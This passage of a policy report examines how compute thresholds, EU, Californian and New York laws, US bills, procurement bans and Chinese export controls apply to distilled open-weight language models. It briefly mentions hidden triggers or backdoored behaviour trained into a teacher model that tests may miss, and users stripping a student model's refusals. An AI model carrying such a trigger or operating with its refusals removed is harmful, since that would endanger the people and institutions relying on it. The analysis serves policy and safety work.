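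Even a developer that runs the right kind of test has to decide which attacker to test for. Zhang proposes describing the imagined attacker by six characteristics: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. If a model gives no useful help to a lone amateur with a month and $1,000, that is little evidence of how much it would help a trained team with a year and $1 million. Two developers who imagined different attackers could therefore both report that their models were safe. If they wrote down these assumptions before testing, as medical researchers do with their trial plans, outsiders could compare the results and see which attackers nobody had considered.

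## Laws and proposals that apply to distilled open-weight models

Most laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing, to large companies, or to developers from particular countries. A distilled model can fall outside all of these laws because a small team anywhere can cheaply train one from another developer's much more expensive model. European and Californian laws impose few requirements on most distilled models, and in the United States the rules that would require tests before release are still bills.

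### Why compute thresholds miss most students

Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. Running the text through the model takes about two of these, and working out how to adjust the weights takes the other four. Fine-tuning a student with 32 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens therefore takes about

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

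Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The fine-tuning requires about one five-thousandth of that number. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, it would take about 1,300 chip-hours and cost less than $3,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Adding the base model's training changes the total a lot, but usually not the legal result. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations:

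| Threshold | Operations | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning plus base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> | 52 times below | 35 times above |
| EU, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,200 times below | 3 times below |
| California, frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> | 52,000 times below | 29 times below |

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came close to R1 in mathematics, although fine-tuning it took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train R1.

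Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. R1 itself is probably below the European threshold, since DeepSeek trained its base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuning of a student model would also cover many university projects and harmless business tools.

### The European Union's rules

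The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't because of its revenue threshold.

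The summary of training data could reveal which model a student model was distilled from. In the Commission's template, developers state whether they trained on text from other models, including through distillation, and name those models. A company that had secretly collected Claude's outputs would have to disclose it or publish a false summary.

But someone who fine-tunes an existing model usually has none of these duties. The Commission treats that person as the developer of a new general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training. For the Qwen student, that threshold is about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, equivalent to fine-tuning on six trillion tokens, 600 times as many as in the example. If the fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing the original training used, the default threshold for an ordinary model is a third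 of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That allows fine-tuning on about 170 billion tokens, roughly 40 times the size of DeepSeek's set.

The Commission also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little for trace distillation. A teacher model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so R1 would need about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations to generate 10 billion tokens. Even if the developer discarded half of R1's output, the total would be about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, or roughly 1/3,000 of the systemic-risk threshold.

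Counting the teacher's computation could matter more when distillation continues throughout a model's original training. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters, on about 22 trillion tokens, using 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Its teacher, Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters, and running it over all those tokens would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Maverick would be over the threshold if that computation counted in full and well under it if not.

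The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. It may consider the model's size, benchmark results, training data quality and number of users. This is the Act's best way to cover an unusually dangerous student model, but someone first has to notice the danger, and people have already downloaded an open-weight model by the time officials have gathered its benchmark results and user numbers.

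For models above the threshold, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their safety duties. A developer may do less testing on a model if it can show that the model is at least about as safe as one it has already fully assessed. The developer needs to understand the earlier model well, find no new way for the later model to cause serious harm, and check that the later model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks.

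A student distilled from the developer's own flagship will often meet the benchmark condition, but that alone shouldn't qualify it for lighter treatment, since students are often less safe than their teachers. The Code doesn't allow lighter treatment when known differences in safeguards or in how people can use the model might increase the risk, so an open student of a closed flagship should normally get a full assessment.

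### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, so developers can't avoid the law by splitting one project into stages, but it doesn't include the compute used to train a separate teacher model.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release one and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a safety standard that a model must pass, and it applies equally to open and closed models.

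Even a student model from one of the largest companies can fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. OpenAI used about 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish a report on the model, although the company chose to publish far more.

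New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer distilled from one of these, if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The act's definition of distillation included training on a larger model's outputs, so it covered distillation from reasoning traces.

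The $5 million minimum would still have excluded the student model in the example, whose fine-tuning costs almost 1,900 times less. It would mainly have covered large students that a well-funded company trained from scratch with a teacher's help. A student of R1 would have been exempt however much it cost to train, because R1's own training cost too little for R1 to count as a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no separate provision for distilled models.

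Congress could override both states. In June 2026, House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft bill to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states from requiring tests before release but still let them regulate how people use AI. Obernolte introduced a revised bill in July. It would override less state law than critics of the draft had feared, according to *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026).

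### From monitoring to testing in Washington

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify limits on publishing model weights. It advised the federal government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. The Trump administration withdrew the controls in May 2025. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish. The plan also told government testers to examine leading models, including Chinese ones, for national-security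 risks.

In 2026 the administration moved closer to testing models before release, which Anthropic welcomed in its July statement on open weights. The main result so far is a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed it with President Trump on 29 September, in the same month that he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". Republican senators meanwhile blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. The accord commits only those who signed it, so it does not apply to other companies, such as a start-up that distils an open-weight model and publishes the student.

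Several measures would go further, and only one of those below is already law:

| Measure | Main effect | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act, section 1532 | Restricts military use of AI from DeepSeek and its parent | In force |
| H.R. 8283, the distillation bill | Lists and penalises foreign groups that extract closed American models | Committee approved it in April 2026 |
| H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports for the largest developers | Introduced in July 2026 |
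| H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promotes American open models | Subcommittee approved it in September 2026 |
| Senate draft on AI safety | Lets the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| 2027 defence bill, Senate version, section 1651 | Defines derivative models | Negotiators released a compromise bill in December 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's July bill, would set requirements that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says it would apply only to a handful of companies. It would therefore cover OpenAI or Google but probably not a small company that distils a model like Kimi K3, even if the distilled model turned out to be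 dangerous.

Whitford adds that the Commerce Department could issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment. The Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Suspension orders suit closed models, which a company can switch off within hours. An order could make American hosting companies remove an open model's published weights, but to stop the model from spreading, officials would have to know about it and act before its release.

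Some members of Congress want more open models. Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department identify what discourages people from using American open models and work with companies to promote them. The bill is also meant to encourage safeguards for consumers, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The bill is compatible with mandatory testing as long as the small developers it is meant to help can afford the tests.

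None of this legislation is moving quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees during the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

### Procurement bans and derivative models

The 2026 defence act contains a ban that is already in force. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, "covered" AI includes anything developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or entities associated with High Flyer. The definition also covers AI from companies that are on certain government lists or under foreign influence.

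Defining a model by its developer gives odd results for students, whose weights and traces often come from different companies:

| Student | Original weights | Traces | Developer | Covered as DeepSeek's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Meta | DeepSeek's R1 | DeepSeek | Yes |
| OpenThoughts' model trained on 114,000 examples | Alibaba | DeepSeek's R1 | Academic researchers | Apparently not |
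| s1 | Alibaba | Google's Gemini | Academic researchers | No |

The ban covers a student model that DeepSeek built on American weights. It doesn't seem to cover a student that another developer trained from R1, even one built on Chinese weights, because DeepSeek didn't develop it. Defining the ban by developer makes more sense if the concern is paying DeepSeek or depending on it for updates. If the concern is a hidden behaviour that DeepSeek trained into R1, the ban should depend on what each student learned from R1.

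Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 defines derivative models. Any such definition has to specify whether a student model counts as derived from its teacher. A narrow definition might cover only models that start from another model's weights, which would include a fine-tuned copy of R1 but not a Qwen model trained on R1's traces. If the definition instead covered any model trained on another's outputs, it could also include Nvidia's Nemotron models, which were trained partly on outputs from Chinese models, and perhaps models trained on web pages that contain other models' answers.

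The narrow definition is also easier to enforce. An investigator with both sets of weights can compare them, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Distillation through text doesn't make the smaller model's weights resemble the larger model's, so a buyer has to rely on the developer's records or a watermark. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that people can adapt and rename a Chinese model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee compared this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace, and argued that models would be harder to trace.

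Section 1634 of the Senate's bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would also require some military contractors to report how they protect model weights and any worrying behaviour they find in their models. It would cover contractors with at least $100 million in AI contracts if they, or the developer of a model they use, spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. A contractor that used a student model from a small start-up might not have to report if it hadn't spent that much itself. If it did have to report, it might need information about an open model's training from a developer with which it had no contract.

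The Senate committee approved its version in June, and the House passed its own in July. Negotiators from both chambers released a compromise text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Neither provision would take effect unless Congress passed, and the president signed, a version that included it.

Buying rules can also include tests. LawAI notes that the 2026 act requires the Defense Department to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses. Such tests could check a student model's behaviour directly, whoever trained it, but they might miss a hidden trigger.

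### The distillation bill and the threat of sanctions

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, is the main bill on unauthorised extraction. Its official purpose is to prevent foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), but the full House had not voted on it by the summer.

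PolicyRisk's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill under which federal agencies would assess AI model theft within 180 days and report to Congress within 210. The bill also includes a confidential channel for companies to share information with the Commerce Department, guidance on defences, and a public list of attackers. The government could then use export controls and emergency sanctions against the groups responsible.

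The offence is hard to define. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the bill a strong starting point but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The concern is reasonable, because safety researchers also send a closed model thousands of questions to study how it behaves, and may train a small model on the answers to test a defence against distillation. A definition based on the number of requests or on training a student model would cover some of these researchers.

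Sanctions may hurt a company, but they have much less effect on models it has already published. The House committee points out that Zhipu is already on the Entity List. The list mainly restricts what suppliers may export to a company, and Zhipu has continued to publish GLM models that Americans can download. The threatened listings over distillation had not happened by October.

Financial sanctions would go further by barring Americans from dealing with a developer at all. Their effect on a published model might depend on its licence. A company that uses DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence needs no further contact with DeepSeek. A large hosting company that needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell Kimi K3 would have to stop selling it, while one below the revenue threshold might be able to continue.

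The law that authorizes most emergency sanctions also has an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked a ban on TikTok. A developer could argue that published weights are informational materials too, but courts haven't decided whether they are.

### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict the export of these models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them from abroad through a website, an app or an API. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

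Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. Models that Americans have already downloaded would therefore be unaffected, but a Chinese developer might need permission to publish its next model. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

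Under the draft, if Alibaba offered a restricted flagship model only through its API, foreign customers could still distill it by training student models on its answers, unless Alibaba's terms or the final rules prohibited this. Without the weights, they would lose access to the model's complete traces and output probabilities. China could then have the same complaint about distillation that American companies now make about Claude and GPT.

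### Tiered release

Under tiered release, test results determine who may have a model's weights. Anyone could download a model with few dangerous abilities. Approved organisations could run a riskier one on their own secure servers, and everyone else would have to use it through a monitored service. Zhipu's green, yellow and red zones are a voluntary version of this system. A legal version would bind the developer and require approved organisations to accept conditions.

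*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives two practical reasons for the middle tier. Lawyers handling confidential documents need models that run on their own machines, and closed models often refuse to help security testers who have permission to attack a system. The firm therefore favours giving professionals access in tiers and holding them accountable for how they use it.

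The middle tier is hard to keep secure. If 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. With ten organisations, the chance falls to about 10%, but far fewer defenders benefit.

An approved organisation could also release much of the model's ability without leaking its weights, by having the model write a million traces, training a small student on them and publishing the student. The rules would need to treat the student as a new model with its own tests. They would also have to cover the traces, since anyone with an ordinary open-weight model and a few thousand dollars could use them to train the same student.

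### Mandatory testing of open and closed models

Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing covers hacking, biology and alignment risks, and fully exempts less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya thinks a rule based on dangerous ability would be easier to justify in law than one based on openness. But the firm doesn't think AI companies should set the threshold alone, because a large developer can afford tests much more easily than a small open-source team.

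A threshold based on ability suits distilled models better than one based on compute or company size, but the regulator has to find out which models exceed it. One solution is for developers to run a cheap screening test on every model above a low level of general ability, with a full assessment of those that do well. Exempting low-scoring models from any developer would be safer than exempting all start-ups, because a start-up can distil a very capable model.

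People upload thousands of altered versions of popular models, so testing every student separately would be impossible. A regulator could require the base model's developer to fine-tune it for harmful tasks and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and let that assessment cover ordinary derivatives. The test would have to include distillation, because fine-tuning a base model only on public biology papers wouldn't show what it could do after training on a stronger model's traces. The assessment would no longer cover new students once a much stronger teacher became available.

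Developers could avoid the rule by publishing anonymously or from a country without such a rule. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that China would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because an outbreak would threaten China too. Without such an agreement, officials would learn more about domestic models under a national rule, but people could still download foreign ones. A developer could also pass by testing its model badly, for example without the tools an attacker would use, so outside testers would need to be able to repeat the tests.

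Courts might apply some of the same pressure after an attack. Mishcon de Reya asks whether publishing a model that later enables a large attack could be negligent, and says there is no precedent. Such a case would be especially complicated for a distilled model, because Alibaba might have trained the original weights and DeepSeek the teacher, while a start-up fine-tuned the student and an anonymous user removed its refusals. The start-up would have a better defence if it had tested the student before publishing it, so the threat of a lawsuit could encourage testing even if no law required it.

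### Penalties for fraud

Legislators could also keep distillation legal but punish dishonest ways of doing it. Such a law would cover people who open accounts under false names, use stolen payment cards or API keys, or get around access controls, and resellers who knowingly help them. It would apply to a distiller who used 20,000 fake accounts, but not to a university that trained a student model on R1's traces or a company that distilled its own flagship model.

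Targeting deception avoids most of the trouble with defining distillation, because investigators would have to prove the deception rather than how the text obtained affected a particular model. Existing laws against fraud and computer crime already cover much of the conduct. New legislation could improve evidence sharing between companies and penalise foreign organisations that direct the fraud from beyond the reach of American courts.

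A distiller could still buy transcripts from a data vendor and say it didn't know how the vendor got them. Legislators could require companies to check where large sets of model outputs come from, as banks have to check the source of large deposits. That would catch more of these sales, but it would also burden honest developers who use public datasets with poor records of their origin.

Penalties for fraud would do little to prevent misuse. A student model that helps people attack hospitals is just as dangerous if its developer paid for every trace and followed every contract, while one trained on stolen traces might only be good at school mathematics. Governments that want to protect both closed developers and the public therefore need separate rules, one based on how the developer got the traces and another based on what the student can do.
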